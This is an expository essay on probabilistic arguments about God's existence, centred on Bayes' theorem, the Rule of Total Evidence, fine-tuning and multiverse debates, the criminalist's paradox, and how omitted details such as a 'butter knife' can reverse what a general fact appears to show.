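# The Rule of Total Evidence and Understated Evidence in Arguments For and Against God's Existence

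## Theism, naturalism and how evidence is weighed between them

Philosophers have long argued for and against God's existence from features of the world such as life, consciousness and widespread suffering. Many now put these arguments in terms of probability. They ask how strongly one should have expected a fact if God exists and how strongly if not, and count it as evidence for whichever hypothesis makes it less surprising. The Rule of Total Evidence is the principle that one should judge a hypothesis on all the relevant evidence one has. Paul Draper thinks that many arguments for God break this rule by understating the evidence, which means reporting a general fact and leaving out known details that would change how that fact bears on God's existence. Theists bring similar charges against arguments from evil. To judge either charge, one needs to know which hypotheses are being compared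 and what makes a fact favour one of them.

### The two hypotheses

In this debate, theism is the hypothesis that an all-powerful, all-knowing, morally perfect person created the natural world. Draper explains these terms in *Natural Selection and the Problem of Evil* (Internet Infidels, 2007). A morally perfect person, at a minimum, never does anything wrong. Even an infinitely old universe would count as created if it depended on God for its existence. Theism is therefore narrower than the claim that some god exists, but it includes none of the doctrines that divide Christians, Muslims and Jews.

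Naturalism is the hypothesis that nothing outside the natural world affects it. Draper counts as natural every physical thing, past, present and future, plus anything that depends on physical things for its existence. A naturalist in this sense can therefore believe that experiences are not physical, so long as brains produce them.

Other works define naturalism differently. Draper (2007), *General Introduction and Acknowledgements (Great Debate)*, defines "metaphysical naturalism" as the denial that supernatural entities exist. This definition is slightly stronger, because even a god who never affected the world would make naturalism false. In *Clarifying the Case for Cosmic Design*, Robin Collins (2008) defends theism against a narrower view, "single-universe" naturalism, on which there is only one universe and it exists as a brute fact.

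Theism and naturalism cannot both be true, but they can both be false. Draper gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017). "Aesthetic deism" is the hypothesis that a being with all of God's power and knowledge made the world, but cared more about a good story than about anyone's welfare. If that is right, theism is false because the creator is not morally perfect, and naturalism is false because there is a creator. (A few philosophers do call themselves both naturalists and theists, but they mean a God who is part of nature.)

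Suppose someone gives theism a probability of 4 percent and naturalism 20 percent, and divides the remaining 76 percent among all other views. For this person, naturalism is five times as probable as theism but still probably false. Theism could likewise be five times as probable as naturalism and still probably be false, and Draper complains that sophisticated theists often act as if refuting naturalism would establish that the particular God they believe in exists.

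A comparison can still show that the less probable hypothesis is probably false. The probabilities of two incompatible hypotheses add up to at most 1, so if naturalism is ten times as probable as theism, the probability of theism is at most one eleventh, or about 9 percent. Draper can therefore argue that theism is very probably false without arguing that naturalism is probably true.

### What one would expect before looking

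The probabilities here are epistemic. They measure how strongly a body of information supports a claim, not how often something happens, since we cannot observe many universes and count how many have a god. Philosophers disagree about what exactly an epistemic probability is. Draper tends to explain it in terms of what a reasonable person would expect. Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic Probabilities are Degrees of Support, not Degrees of (Rational) Belief*, argues that it is the degree to which one claim supports another, whatever anyone believes or ought to believe. The calculations are the same on both views.

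The likelihood of some evidence is its probability assuming that a given hypothesis is true. Draper calls this "predictive power". We already know that conscious beings exist, so in one sense the probability that they exist is 1 on any hypothesis. If we used that probability, no fact we already know could be evidence for anything. We therefore set that knowledge aside and ask what was *antecedently* likely, meaning what we would expect from the hypothesis before looking.

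Draper gives the example of a theft in which money is missing from a safe and a reliable detective reports finding Smith's fingerprints on it. To find the likelihood of the prints if Smith is the thief, we imagine a reasonable person who assumes that Smith did it, has not spoken to the detective, and has to guess whether his prints will be there. We can estimate a likelihood this way even when we already know the fact. Some scientists and philosophers give a theory extra credit for predicting facts that nobody knew yet. Draper thinks this is a mistake, and his method could hardly work otherwise, since most of the facts cited in debates about God have long been known.

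Whether evidence favors one hypothesis over a rival depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the likelihood of the evidence on the first hypothesis divided by its likelihood on the rival. Evidence can therefore be very likely on a hypothesis without supporting it. If Smith manages the store, his prints will be on the safe whether he robbed it or not. Unlikely evidence can still support a hypothesis if it is even less likely on the rival. If Smith is a thief who usually wears gloves, his prints would be a surprise even if he did it, but a much bigger surprise if he didn't.

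### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Bayes' theorem turns this into a rule. Write P(H | E) for the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E. The theorem states that

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

Write the same line for a rival hypothesis R and divide the first by the second. P(E), which is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, cancels:

P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | R)].

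In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds compare the two hypotheses before we count the evidence under discussion, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. We assess all three terms using background knowledge, such as how fingerprints get onto safes.

In the example of the glove-wearing thief, suppose that the odds that Smith took the money are 1 to 10 before the detective calls, and that the chance of finding his prints is 5 percent if he did it and 0.1 percent if he didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 50. Multiplying 1/10 by 50 gives 5, so the odds are now 5 to 1 that Smith is guilty. The prints were improbable on both hypotheses, and the two likelihoods differ by less than five percentage points, but finding the prints makes Smith's guilt probable because the change in the odds depends on the ratio of the likelihoods.

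Smith either took the money or didn't, so odds of 5:1 amount to a probability of five sixths, or about 83 percent. The odds of theism against naturalism don't fix the probability of theism in this way, because both views could be false. If some fact raised those odds from 1:10 to 5:1, the probability of theism might be 83 percent, or it might be 5 percent, with naturalism at 1 percent and some third view at 94 percent.

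Under this equation, people with different prior odds can still agree on how strong the evidence is. Someone who starts at 1 to 1,000 and accepts the same likelihood ratio of 50 for the fingerprints ends at 1 to 20 instead of 5 to 1. Much of the argument about God is similar, with each side trying to establish the likelihood ratio for some fact while setting aside the prior odds.

### Why a hypothesis that says more starts lower

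The prior odds depend partly on earlier evidence and partly on intrinsic probability, which is the probability a hypothesis has from its content alone. Draper also calls this "plausibility".

The least controversial influence on a hypothesis's intrinsic probability is how much it claims. Draper compares three statements: "there is an animal behind the door", "there is a dog behind the door" and "there is a collie in a red scarf behind the door". Each is less probable than the one before because there are more ways for it to be wrong. The order reverses when the statements are denied. "There is no animal behind the door" rules out every ant and spider, so it is a much riskier claim than "there is no collie in a red scarf behind the door". A positive claim is therefore not automatically less probable than a negative one.

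Collins has an example that shows what happens if one forgets this. Roll a die twenty times and write down the sequence. Its probability by chance is about one in 3.6 million billion. Now invent a demon who wanted exactly that sequence and had the power to get it. On the demon hypothesis the sequence was certain, so the likelihood ratio in the demon's favour is astronomical, and yet nobody should be impressed. Collins deals with the case by restricting the method to hypotheses that people had some reason to hold apart from the evidence itself. (Had a group of occultists named the demon and written down the sequence days earlier, he says, the rolls really would count for them.)

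The trouble also shows up in the demons' intrinsic probabilities. There is one possible demon for each sequence, and no reason to favour any of them over the rest. Each particular demon therefore gets one part in 3.6 million billion of the probability that there is a dice-loving demon at all, which exactly cancels the gain.

Logic is enough to compare the content of "this is a dog" and "this is a collie", because being a collie entails being a dog. Neither theism nor naturalism entails the other, so comparing their content takes judgement. Draper notes that theism implies a single ultimate cause of all natural things, with unlimited power, unlimited knowledge and perfect goodness, and concludes "somewhat tentatively" that theism has much more content. He adds that naturalism is simpler in that it attributes more uniformity to the world, since on naturalism everything that affects nature is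 itself natural.

Draper later found a neater argument, which compares two hypotheses. Source physicalism is the view that the physical world came first and produced the mental. Source idealism is the view that the mental came first and produced the physical. Because these views are symmetrical, Draper takes them to be equally probable intrinsically. Theism is a very specific form of source idealism, so it must be far less probable than source idealism, and therefore than source physicalism. The weak point is the claim that the two views are equally probable. *Fundamentality and the prior probability of theism* (2020) argues that, given considerations about what is fundamental, this claim needs more defence than Draper has given it.

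The theist Alvin Plantinga objects at an earlier stage. He says most theists who have considered the matter hold that God's existence is necessary, and a necessary truth would have an intrinsic probability of 1 however much content it had. Draper replies in Internet Infidels' *On the Plausibility of Naturalism and the Seriousness of the Argument* (2007) that an inquirer should treat a hypothesis as neither necessarily true nor necessarily false until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, and that Plantinga gives none. This reply seems fair. Draper adds that if theism is either necessarily true or necessarily false, it is more likely to be necessarily false, but this depends on his view that the arguments for its incoherence are stronger than the ontological argument, which a theist need not share.

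### Three conclusions that arguers run together

Suppose someone has a good argument that a certain fact is more to be expected on H than on its rival. There are three things they might go on to announce:

- *This fact favours H over its rival.* The likelihood ratio is above 1. Prior odds do not come into it.
- *H is more probable than its rival, other evidence held equal.* The prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio come to more than 1, on the assumption that the rest of the evidence does not tip the balance.
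- *H is probably true.* The probability of H is above one half with everything relevant counted.

Richard Swinburne, the best-known defender of probabilistic arguments for theism, makes a related distinction between "C-inductive" arguments, whose premises raise the probability of the conclusion, and "P-inductive" arguments, whose premises make the conclusion more probable than not. Secular Frontier's *F-Inductive Arguments* proposes an intermediate class of arguments that favour one hypothesis over another.

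A fact can favour one hypothesis over a rival while making that hypothesis less probable overall. Suppose theism and naturalism each start with a probability of 30 percent and aesthetic deism with 40, and that some fact has a probability of 10 percent given theism, 1 percent given naturalism and 90 percent given aesthetic deism. The fact favours theism over naturalism by ten to one, but it lowers the probability of theism from 30 percent to under 8.

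In his argument from evil, Draper claims that certain facts about suffering are many times more probable on naturalism than on theism, and that naturalism starts out at least as probable as theism. He concludes that theism is very probably false, *other evidence held equal*. Plantinga replied that most of our reasonable beliefs face some challenge of this form. Draper agrees that such challenges are often harmless, but says this is because we usually have stronger evidence for the challenged belief, and that theists and their critics disagree about whether theism has such evidence.

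The longest stretch of road lies between "favours" and "probably true". In Internet Infidels' *Collins' Case for Cosmic Design* (2008), Draper sets out what Collins would still have to do even if all his design arguments worked and the evidence in them favoured theism over single-universe naturalism. He would have to show:

1. that the greater intrinsic probability of single-universe naturalism does not offset or outweigh the evidence for theism;
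2. that other evidence on the naturalist side, such as horrific undeserved suffering, does not do so either;
3. that the two together do not.

The last item can change which view is favored. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 50 for theism and the prior odds are 1 to 10 against it, theism is ahead at 5 to 1. It is also ahead at 5 to 1 if the prior odds are even but there is contrary evidence with a ratio of 1 to 10. With both the unfavorable prior odds and the contrary evidence, theism is behind at 1 to 2.

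Completing those tasks would show only that theism is more probable than *single-universe* naturalism. Collins would also have to show that theism is more probable than naturalism in general, which is less specific and therefore more probable than the single-universe version. To conclude that theism is probably true, he would then have to rule out that theism and naturalism are both improbable. Showing that theism is *highly* probable would require further argument.

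Collins accepts most of this. He says his evidence was never meant to establish that God exists, and he doubts that anyone can assign theism a prior probability objectively. He points out that physicists asked why they accept general relativity would cite the evidence for it and would probably have no idea what its prior probability was. That is a reasonable defence of arguing about one fact at a time, but it does not get him any further along Draper's list, because theism's overall probability still depends on its prior probability, even if the prior is hard to estimate.

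Secular Frontier's *Weighing Theistic Evidence Against Naturalistic Evidence* imagines five facts that favour theism, including consciousness and the life-permitting conditions of the universe, and five that favour naturalism, including the biological role of pain and the dependence of minds on brains. Without numbers for either set, it is hard to see how anyone could show that one outweighs the other. The post suggests that some comparisons are easy. Theism entails that there is consciousness, since God would be conscious, so consciousness has a likelihood of 1 on theism and must be much stronger evidence than a weak argument for naturalism. But the strength of this evidence also depends on how likely consciousness is on naturalism. If that likelihood were 0.9, the ratio between the two would be about 1.1, and consciousness would favour theism only slightly.

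## The rule that all relevant evidence must be used

A likelihood ratio doesn't determine which facts should be counted. Suppose a prosecutor tells the jury that Smith's fingerprints were on the safe but omits that Smith manages the store. The prosecutor's statement is true, and it leads the jury to a high likelihood ratio in favor of guilt. But the jury misjudges the case, because the omitted fact would have brought the ratio back to about 1.

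The Rule of Total Evidence forbids this kind of selection. *In Defense of the Requirement of Total Evidence* (Draper 2020) describes it as a duty to "endeavor to take into account all of the relevant evidence" one has. The rule can only require an honest attempt, because nobody can recall everything they know that bears on a question. *Are Roses Really Red?*, a post on the philosopher Philip Goff's blog, words the rule more narrowly, saying that one should not ignore what a specific piece of evidence implies and consider a weaker piece instead. "Weaker" here means less informative, as "Jack carries a knife" is weaker than "Jack carries a butter knife".

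### Bernoulli, Carnap and Reichenbach

*The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* (Sikorski and Gebharter, 2025) traces the rule back to Bernoulli, one of the founders of probability theory. Philosophers more often credit Rudolf Carnap, who discussed it in the 1940s. Carnap gave the example of a judge who has to estimate the probability that a defendant is guilty. If the judge disregarded relevant facts that he knew, Carnap wrote, "everybody would regard such a procedure as wrong".

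Hans Reichenbach came to much the same rule by asking how statistics bear on a single case. Suppose it rains on 20 percent of days in a sunny region, but on 95 percent of days after the barometer falls. The barometer fell today. Tomorrow belongs to both classes of days, so the statistics alone do not determine whether its chance of rain is 20 or 95 percent. Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which one has evidence, which here gives 95 percent. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, points out that this is the Rule of Total Evidence applied to individual predictions.

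### When one may leave evidence out

Sikorski and Gebharter use a more exact version of the rule. It compares two descriptions of what one knows, where the more detailed one entails the less detailed one but not the other way round. One should reason from the more detailed description *if switching between them would change the assessment*, and may use either one otherwise.

One may drop a piece of information I when P(H | E and I) = P(H | E), where H is the hypothesis and E is the rest of the evidence. Someone who wants to know whether a coin is biased can report seven heads in ten independent tosses and leave out the order in which they fell. Given seven heads, all 120 possible orders are equally probable whatever the bias, so the order gives no further information about it.

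Whether a fact is relevant depends on what else one knows. Schurz imagines a woodworking factory hiring for a job that takes a lot of strength. Men are stronger on average, so an applicant's sex is relevant if the factory knows nothing else. Once it has tested each applicant's strength and the other qualities that matter directly, sex drops out:

P(qualified | strength and sex) = P(qualified | strength).

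If the factory cannot run the tests, sex remains statistically relevant, and Schurz accepts that hiring the people with the best expected performance will then be unfair to some individuals. The factory may still have a good moral reason to ignore sex, but that reason concerns how to treat people and does not change what is probable.

A fact that barely matters by itself can also change the significance of other evidence. Smith's job as store manager is weak evidence about his guilt, since most managers don't rob their own safes, but it changes how strongly his fingerprints count against him. So before omitting a detail, one has to consider how it bears on the hypothesis in combination with the rest of the evidence, not just separately.

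### Coherence is not enough

Why use everything? One might prefer to go on believing that tomorrow will be sunny and not think about the barometer.

Carl Hempel and Patrick Suppes thought that the probability axioms already exclude this. For any hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E).

If a person is certain of E, then P(E) is 1 and P(not-E) is 0, so the second half of the sum is zero and P(H) = P(H | E). For example, someone who is certain that the barometer has fallen, and who gives rain a 95 percent chance if it has, must give rain a 95 percent chance. Any other number would make the person's probabilities incoherent, meaning that they would contradict one another.

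Schurz finds this argument insufficient because real people do not have a complete set of probabilities that reflects all they know. They recall a few facts that seem relevant and estimate from those. Someone who has read two conflicting forecasts can easily forget one of them, and needs a rule that requires them to look for it.

The other reason seems to me to be the stronger one.

 

Coherence only requires that a person's probabilities fit together. Someone who has seen the barometer fall can meet this requirement either by raising the probability of rain from 20 to 95 percent, or by becoming less sure that the barometer fell and keeping the probability of rain at 20 percent. Both sets of beliefs are coherent, so anyone who thinks that suppressing the reading is a mistake needs an argument that goes beyond coherence.

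### Good's proof

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good argued for this rule by showing that a person who uses free evidence can expect to do at least as well as one who ignores it. In Schurz's version, a walker leaves today for a mountain tour tomorrow and has to decide whether to take an umbrella.

A walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and the chance of rain is 0.2. Carrying the umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0 either way. The expected utility of an action is the sum of its values in each circumstance, weighted by the probability of that circumstance. Without further evidence, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 and leaving it at home has 0, so the walker should leave it at home.

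A barometer provides further evidence. The chance of rain is 0.95 if the barometer has fallen and 0.15 if it hasn't. Since the overall chance of rain is 0.2, the probability f that the barometer falls must satisfy 0.95f + 0.15(1 − f) = 0.2. This makes f 0.0625, or one day in sixteen.

After a fall, carrying the umbrella is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8. Otherwise it is worth 0.15 × 3 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.4. The walker has these options:

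| Policy | Barometer has fallen (0.0625) | Barometer has not fallen (0.9375) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry the umbrella | 2.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Never carry it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry it only after a fall | 2.8 | 0 | 0.175 |

The proof has two steps. First, a policy that ignores the barometer has the same expected value whether or not there is a barometer. "Always carry" comes to 0.0625 × 2.8 − 0.9375 × 0.4 = −0.2, as before. Second, someone who looks at the barometer can choose the better action in each column, while someone who doesn't must take the same action in both. Choosing the better action in each column never gives a lower average than the best single action, and it gives a higher one whenever the better action differs between columns. Here the gain is 0.175.

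For any set of actions A and possible observations F, this becomes

Σ P(F) × max EU(A | F) ≥ max Σ P(F) × EU(A | F),

where EU is expected utility, the sums run over the observations, and "max" picks the best action. Nothing depends on the particular utilities. Schurz imagines a dictator who punishes people for carrying umbrellas in the rain. Looking at the barometer still could not lower the walker's expected utility, though it would no longer raise it, because leaving the umbrella at home would be best whatever the reading.

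Paul Horwich objected that the proof covers only practical decisions, whereas the rule is about what to believe. Schurz replies that the "actions" can be predictions, with a score for accuracy in place of the utilities. In the weather example, for instance, a forecaster who ignores the barometer should predict a dry day every time, and will be right 80 percent of the time. One who predicts rain after the barometer falls, and a dry day otherwise, will be right about 86 percent of the time.

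The proof assumes that gathering evidence takes no effort. If the effort of reading the barometer reduced the walker's utility by more than 0.175, it would be better not to read it. McLaughlin (1970), in *Rationality and Total Evidence*, argued on related grounds that a rational inquirer should look for the optimal amount of evidence, not all of it. This is a good objection to a rule that one must always *gather* more evidence. It has much less force against a rule about using evidence one already has, which is the rule at issue in arguments about God. Everyone in the debate already knows that brain injuries affect the mind, and taking this into account requires very little effort. A walker who has already seen the barometer fall but leaves the umbrella at home loses an expected 2.8 in utility without saving the effort of reading the barometer.

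Schurz also assumes that the walker's choice is not a sign of what the weather will be. That assumption fails in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor has set the rewards according to a forecast of your choice. Schurz sets such cases aside because he thinks it is pointless to advise people whose choices the past has already settled. Many decision theorists would not accept this reason, but the problem does not affect the barometer example or most ordinary evidence.

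Good's result is about averages, and it relies on the person's own probabilities being reasonable. On one day in twenty after the reading falls, the sun shines and the walker doesn't need the umbrella, but the walker was still right to use the reading.

### Some universe, or this universe?

The most sustained attack on the rule arose from a dispute in cosmology. Life is apparently possible only if certain physical constants lie within very narrow ranges. Some people take this "fine-tuning" as evidence for God, while others take it as evidence for many universes with different constants, since having more universes makes it more likely that at least one permits life.

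Ian Hacking in 1987, and Roger White more fully in 2000, objected that this argument for many universes starts from the wrong evidence. We know that *some* universe permits life, but we also know, more specifically, that *this* one does. Suppose the constants of each universe are set at random, with n equally probable settings of which only one permits life. The chance that our universe gets that setting is 1/n however many other universes there are, just as a roll of the dice is no more likely to come up double six because people are rolling dice elsewhere.

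White defended the appeal to the specific fact with an example that Goff (2024) repeats in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*. White feels sick, and somebody suggests that Adam got drunk last night. White answers that Adam's drinking would not make White sick. The other person replies that it would still make it more probable that *someone in the room* feels sick, and someone does. This reply is plainly bad because it replaces a specific fact with a vaguer one.

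In *Probabilistic Arguments for Multiple Universes*, Draper, Draper and Pust (2007) agree with White but think he had not explained why the specific fact should prevail. They compare one universe with two, and give each universe an even chance of permitting life. The probability that at least one universe permits life is 1/2 if there is one and 3/4 if there are two, so the general fact favours two universes by a ratio of 3 to 2.

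Given that at least one universe permits life, the probability that ours does depends on how many universes there are. If ours is the only one, the probability is 1. If there are two, three equally probable cases remain: both permit life, only ours does, or only the other does. Ours permits life in two of the three, so the probability is 2/3. The ratio for this detail is therefore 2/3, and multiplying it by the general fact's ratio of 3/2 gives 1. The general fact supports the existence of a second universe, but the detail that ours permits life exactly cancels that support.

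Much of the later argument has been about a sleeper called Jane. In P. J. McGrath's version, an unknown number of players each roll two dice once, and someone wakes Jane if any of them gets a double six. When she wakes, she is right to infer that there were several players, because her chance of waking is under 3 percent with one player and about 25 percent with ten. In White's version, there may be several sleepers, each with a different partner, and Jane wakes only if *her* partner rolls a double six. Her chance is then 1 in 36 however many others are asleep, so waking gives her no evidence about the others.

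White thinks we are in the position of the Jane who has her own partner. If a different universe had permitted life instead, other beings would have lived in it and we would not have existed, since we were not disembodied spirits waiting for a suitable universe.

Some people have objected to Goff that Jane exists before anyone rolls the dice, whereas we did not exist before our universe. He responds with a version in which Jane was conceived through IVF. She discovers that her doctor, during a breakdown, had decided to roll two dice and fertilise the egg only if both landed on six. It would be silly for her to conclude that many other doctors must have done the same with other eggs. She could reasonably suspect that her own doctor had rolled many times for her egg, but that would correspond to one universe getting many chances rather than to many universes.

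Saad argues in *Fine-Tuning Should Make Us More Confident that Other Universes Exist* that experts disagree too much for anyone to be certain of the objection, and that this uncertainty is enough to give fine-tuning some weight. He imagines one coin that decides whether there are one or two dice-rollers, and another that decides whether you are in White's version of the story or McGrath's. You see neither coin. If there is one roller, your chance of waking is about 2.8 percent. If there are two, it is the average of 2.8 percent and 5.5 percent, or about 4.1 percent. Waking therefore favours two rollers by roughly 1.5 to 1. Saad's argument follows the Rule of Total Evidence, since it adds the disagreement among experts to the total.

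### A fish called Asha

Epstein (2016), in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Requirement of Total Evidence*, goes further and rejects the rule. He has two counterexamples.

One of Epstein's examples uses McGrath's Jane, who wakes if anybody rolls a double six. White had said that her evidence is only that she has woken up. Epstein points out that she can invent a name, "Asha", for the player whose roll woke her. She then knows that *Asha* rolled a double six. The chance of that was 1 in 36 no matter how many people were playing, so this more specific evidence does not suggest that there were several. If the rule obliges Jane to use it, she loses a good reason to think there were several players just by making up a name.

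In the other, you know that the fish in a lake are either mostly large or mostly small. You net a large fish, which is evidence that they are mostly large. But you have also caught a particular fish, named Asha. You were no more likely to catch Asha if the other fish were large than if they were small, so again the specific evidence seems to have no bearing.

Epstein would replace the rule with the Predesignation Requirement, which says to describe the outcome of a chance process in terms that were salient before you observed it. Scientists already follow a similar principle when they fix their hypotheses before looking at the data. Before the catch, you could divide the possible outcomes into large fish and small fish, but not into Asha and the rest. If you had caught a different fish, you would have drawn the line somewhere else. But White's Jane knew in advance that she had a partner of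 her own, so she does have to use that detail. Nobody could single out our universe before it existed, so Epstein concludes that we should state our evidence as "someone observes that some universe permits life", which supports many universes.

Draper (2020) replies that neither case is a real counterexample on at least one very natural reading of the rule. Barrett and Sober (2020), in *The Requirement of Total Evidence*, conclude that Epstein wrongly analysed the case that interests them most.

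Draper and his co-authors had dealt with a very similar case thirteen years earlier. Neil Manson and Michael Thrush had imagined an oracle who knows every uranium atom by name and reports that exactly one atom in a sample, Fred, decayed in the past hour. Other atoms do not make Fred any likelier to decay, so naming Fred appears to remove the evidence that the sample contains many atoms. Draper and colleagues answer that we also learn from the report that Fred is *in the sample*, which is more probable if the sample contains many atoms. Once we count that, the report supports many atoms exactly as strongly with the name as without it.

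The same reasoning applies to the fish. Suppose the lake holds ten fish, and either nine are large or only one is. The probability of catching a large fish is 9/10 on the first hypothesis and 1/10 on the second. Learning that the fish is Asha would cancel this ratio of 9 only if a large catch were nine times more likely to be Asha when the lake held mostly small fish. That would be so if you already knew that Asha was a large fish in this lake. She would then be one of nine large fish on the first hypothesis and the only one on the second, and the probability of catching her would be 1/10 on both. You would be right to conclude that the catch favors neither hypothesis, because catching a fish you knew was there is no evidence about the others. But in Epstein's story you first learn of Asha by catching her, so his calculation treats her presence as background knowledge when it is part of the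 new evidence.

Epstein foresaw this reply. It requires that Asha is more likely to be in the lake if most of the fish are large, and he sees no reason to believe that, since large fish that are not her ancestors do nothing to bring her into existence. He is right about the biology, but the probabilities in question are epistemic. If you know that a large fish called Asha lives in one of two lakes, one with nine large fish and the other with one, she is more likely to be in the lake with nine, although no fish in it caused her to be there. If "Asha" is only a label for whichever fish comes up, it adds nothing to "I caught a large fish", much as the order of the coin tosses added nothing to the number of heads. The ratio is 9 either way. Jane's invented name for the dice-roller is also a label of this kind.

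This defence of the rule creates a difficulty for White. If Asha's presence in the lake is part of what you learned, why isn't our universe's existence part of what we learned? Draper and colleagues say that White is assessing an argument from *fine-tuning*, and so takes our universe's existence as given. Boyce defends the same choice in *On Essentialist and Anti-Essentialist Replies to the This-Universe Objection*. He argues that, once we take our universe's existence as given, other universes do not make it more likely to be fine-tuned. This holds even if our universe could not have had different constants, because the probability that it is fine-tuned would then be 1 with or without the others.

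That seems a fair way to isolate what fine-tuning contributes. But for anyone asking whether there are many universes, the rule also requires counting the fact that our universe exists, since we know that too. Draper and colleagues examine one argument that does this and find it unconvincing. They also doubt whether a person's own existence can coherently be evidence for anything. So people can accept the Rule of Total Evidence and still disagree about the multiverse if they differ over what our existence shows.

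Goff seems to have changed his mind about the rule. *Why the Multiverse Can’t Explain Fine-Tuning* (2022), another post on his blog, grants that the rule has exceptions. By 2024 he thought that Draper's analysis disposes of the supposed counterexamples.

Even if Epstein were right, his principle would do little to protect the arguments for God that Draper criticises. The details Draper accuses theists of leaving out can be described in advance, and are not just names attached afterwards to whatever was observed. For example, anyone could describe the possibility that minds depend on brains, and form expectations about it, before finding out whether it was true.

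### The fingerprint examiner who knows the DNA result

Sikorski and Gebharter's counterexample comes from forensic science. An examiner has to decide whether a print from a crime scene matches a suspect's finger, but the print is too smudged to support a positive identification. She also knows that DNA from the same print implicates the suspect, and DNA analysis is the more reliable method. Using the DNA result would make her conclusion more likely to be correct, and the Rule of Total Evidence seems to require her to use it.

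Most writers on forensic method think she should not do this. The National Commission on Forensic Science recommended in 2016 that examiners rely only on "task-relevant" information, such as the kind of surface the print was on. Some laboratories hide other results from their examiners for this reason. The psychologist Jeff Kukucka remarks that an untrained person could be respectably accurate by always agreeing with the DNA, and that it would be absurd to call them a fingerprint expert.

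The harm occurs in court. Suppose the DNA result favours the suspect as the source of the print by 100 to 1, and the smudged print alone does so by 2 to 1. If the two tests are independent, their combined weight is 200 to 1. But the examiner lets the DNA sway her and reports a definite match. The court believes a definite match is worth 50 to 1 and multiplies this by the 100 for the DNA, so it counts the DNA twice and arrives at 5,000 to 1. In this "criminalist's paradox", information that makes the examiner's own conclusion more reliable can make the court's conclusion less reliable.

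Sikorski and Gebharter infer that the rule does not hold for well-defined procedures such as fingerprint analysis. They propose two restricted versions for these cases. Under one, a procedure should use all the evidence it can take as input, and under the other, all task-relevant evidence. They think the problem also arises outside the courts, for example when a researcher's knowledge of earlier trials of a chemical influences the design of a new trial.

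Probably none of this refutes the rule as a principle for judging hypotheses. If someone asked the examiner to bet on whether the suspect left the print, she would be foolish to ignore the DNA. But the court needs her to report how much the print adds to the evidence it already has. The court must then combine her report with the DNA, the alibi and everything else, and Sikorski and Gebharter agree that a judge should follow the original rule in doing so. Keeping the DNA result from the examiner helps the judge follow the rule correctly.

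The judge's total evidence also includes how the examiner reached her conclusion. Kotzen notes in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* that a person's complete evidence often includes background information about how it was collected. If the judge knew how far the DNA had swayed the examiner, he could correct for it and nothing would be lost. In practice nobody can measure this, perhaps not even the examiner, so it is safer to keep the results separate from the start. The case does count against a more demanding rule, on which everyone who contributes a piece of evidence must first take account of all the other pieces. That rule did not apply to the judge in Carnap's example, since he was drawing the final conclusion.

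A philosopher who estimates the likelihood ratio for a single fact, such as the existence of consciousness, is like the examiner. The philosopher may set aside unrelated evidence for the moment, provided that whoever draws the conclusion about God puts it back and counts it once. But an examiner who knew that a print was smudged would have to say so in her report, even under Sikorski and Gebharter's restricted versions of the rule, because the smudging affects what the print itself shows.

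## How details can weaken or reverse the support of a general fact

How much an omitted detail matters depends on how likely it was on each hypothesis. This is true of both a smudge on a fingerprint and a fact left out of an argument for God.

### The two-factor formula

Let F be the general fact that some people have experiences that seem to them to be of God, and let S be the specific fact that most of these people already believed in God. Let T be theism and N naturalism. We want the likelihood ratio of F and S together.

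The probability that two claims are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other *given the first*. If 30 percent of households own a dog, and 10 percent of dog-owning households own a collie, then 3 percent of households own a collie. So on the assumption that theism is true,

P(F & S | T) = P(F | T) × P(S | F & T).

The same equation holds with N in place of T. Dividing one by the other gives

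P(F & S | T) / P(F & S | N) = [P(F | T) / P(F | N)] × [P(S | F & T) / P(S | F & N)].

The left side is the likelihood ratio of the fuller evidence. The first bracket, which we can call the general ratio, is all that an argument from F alone provides. The second bracket, the detail ratio, compares how strongly one should expect S on each hypothesis, given F.

To estimate the detail ratio, one has to imagine a world in which naturalism is true and people still have religious experiences, however surprising that may be. The general ratio already accounts for how surprising F is under naturalism and how expected it is under theism, so the detail ratio does not count either again.

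If the general ratio is above 1 and the detail ratio is below 1, the detail weakens the support that F gave to theism. If their product is also below 1, the detail reverses that support, and the fuller evidence favours naturalism.

### The butter knife

In his 2008 essay for Internet Infidels, Draper describes a prosecutor who tells the jury that the defendant bought a knife a few days before the victim was stabbed, but does not mention that it was a butter knife. Draper gives no numbers, so suppose the probability of buying a knife that week is 0.4 if the defendant is guilty and 0.1 if he is innocent. Given that he bought one, suppose the probability that it was a butter knife is 0.05 if he is guilty and 0.5 if he is innocent.

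| | If guilty | If innocent | Guilt to innocence |
|---|---|---|---|
| He buys a knife | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 to 1 |
| It is a butter knife, given that he buys one | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 to 10 |
| He buys a butter knife | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2 to 5 |

The bare purchase favours guilt by 4 to 1. With the detail included, the evidence favours innocence by 5 to 2.

Buying a knife can be evidence of guilt while buying a butter knife is evidence of innocence, because the ratio of 4 to 1 was an average over all the knives he might have bought. The probability that he bought some other kind of knife is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 if he is guilty and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 if he is innocent, a ratio of 7.6. Innocent buyers choose butter knives half the time, so the ratios of 0.4 for a butter knife and 7.6 for any other knife get equal weight and average to 4. A juror who knows only that he bought a knife should use this average, but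 one who knows which kind he bought should use the ratio for that kind.

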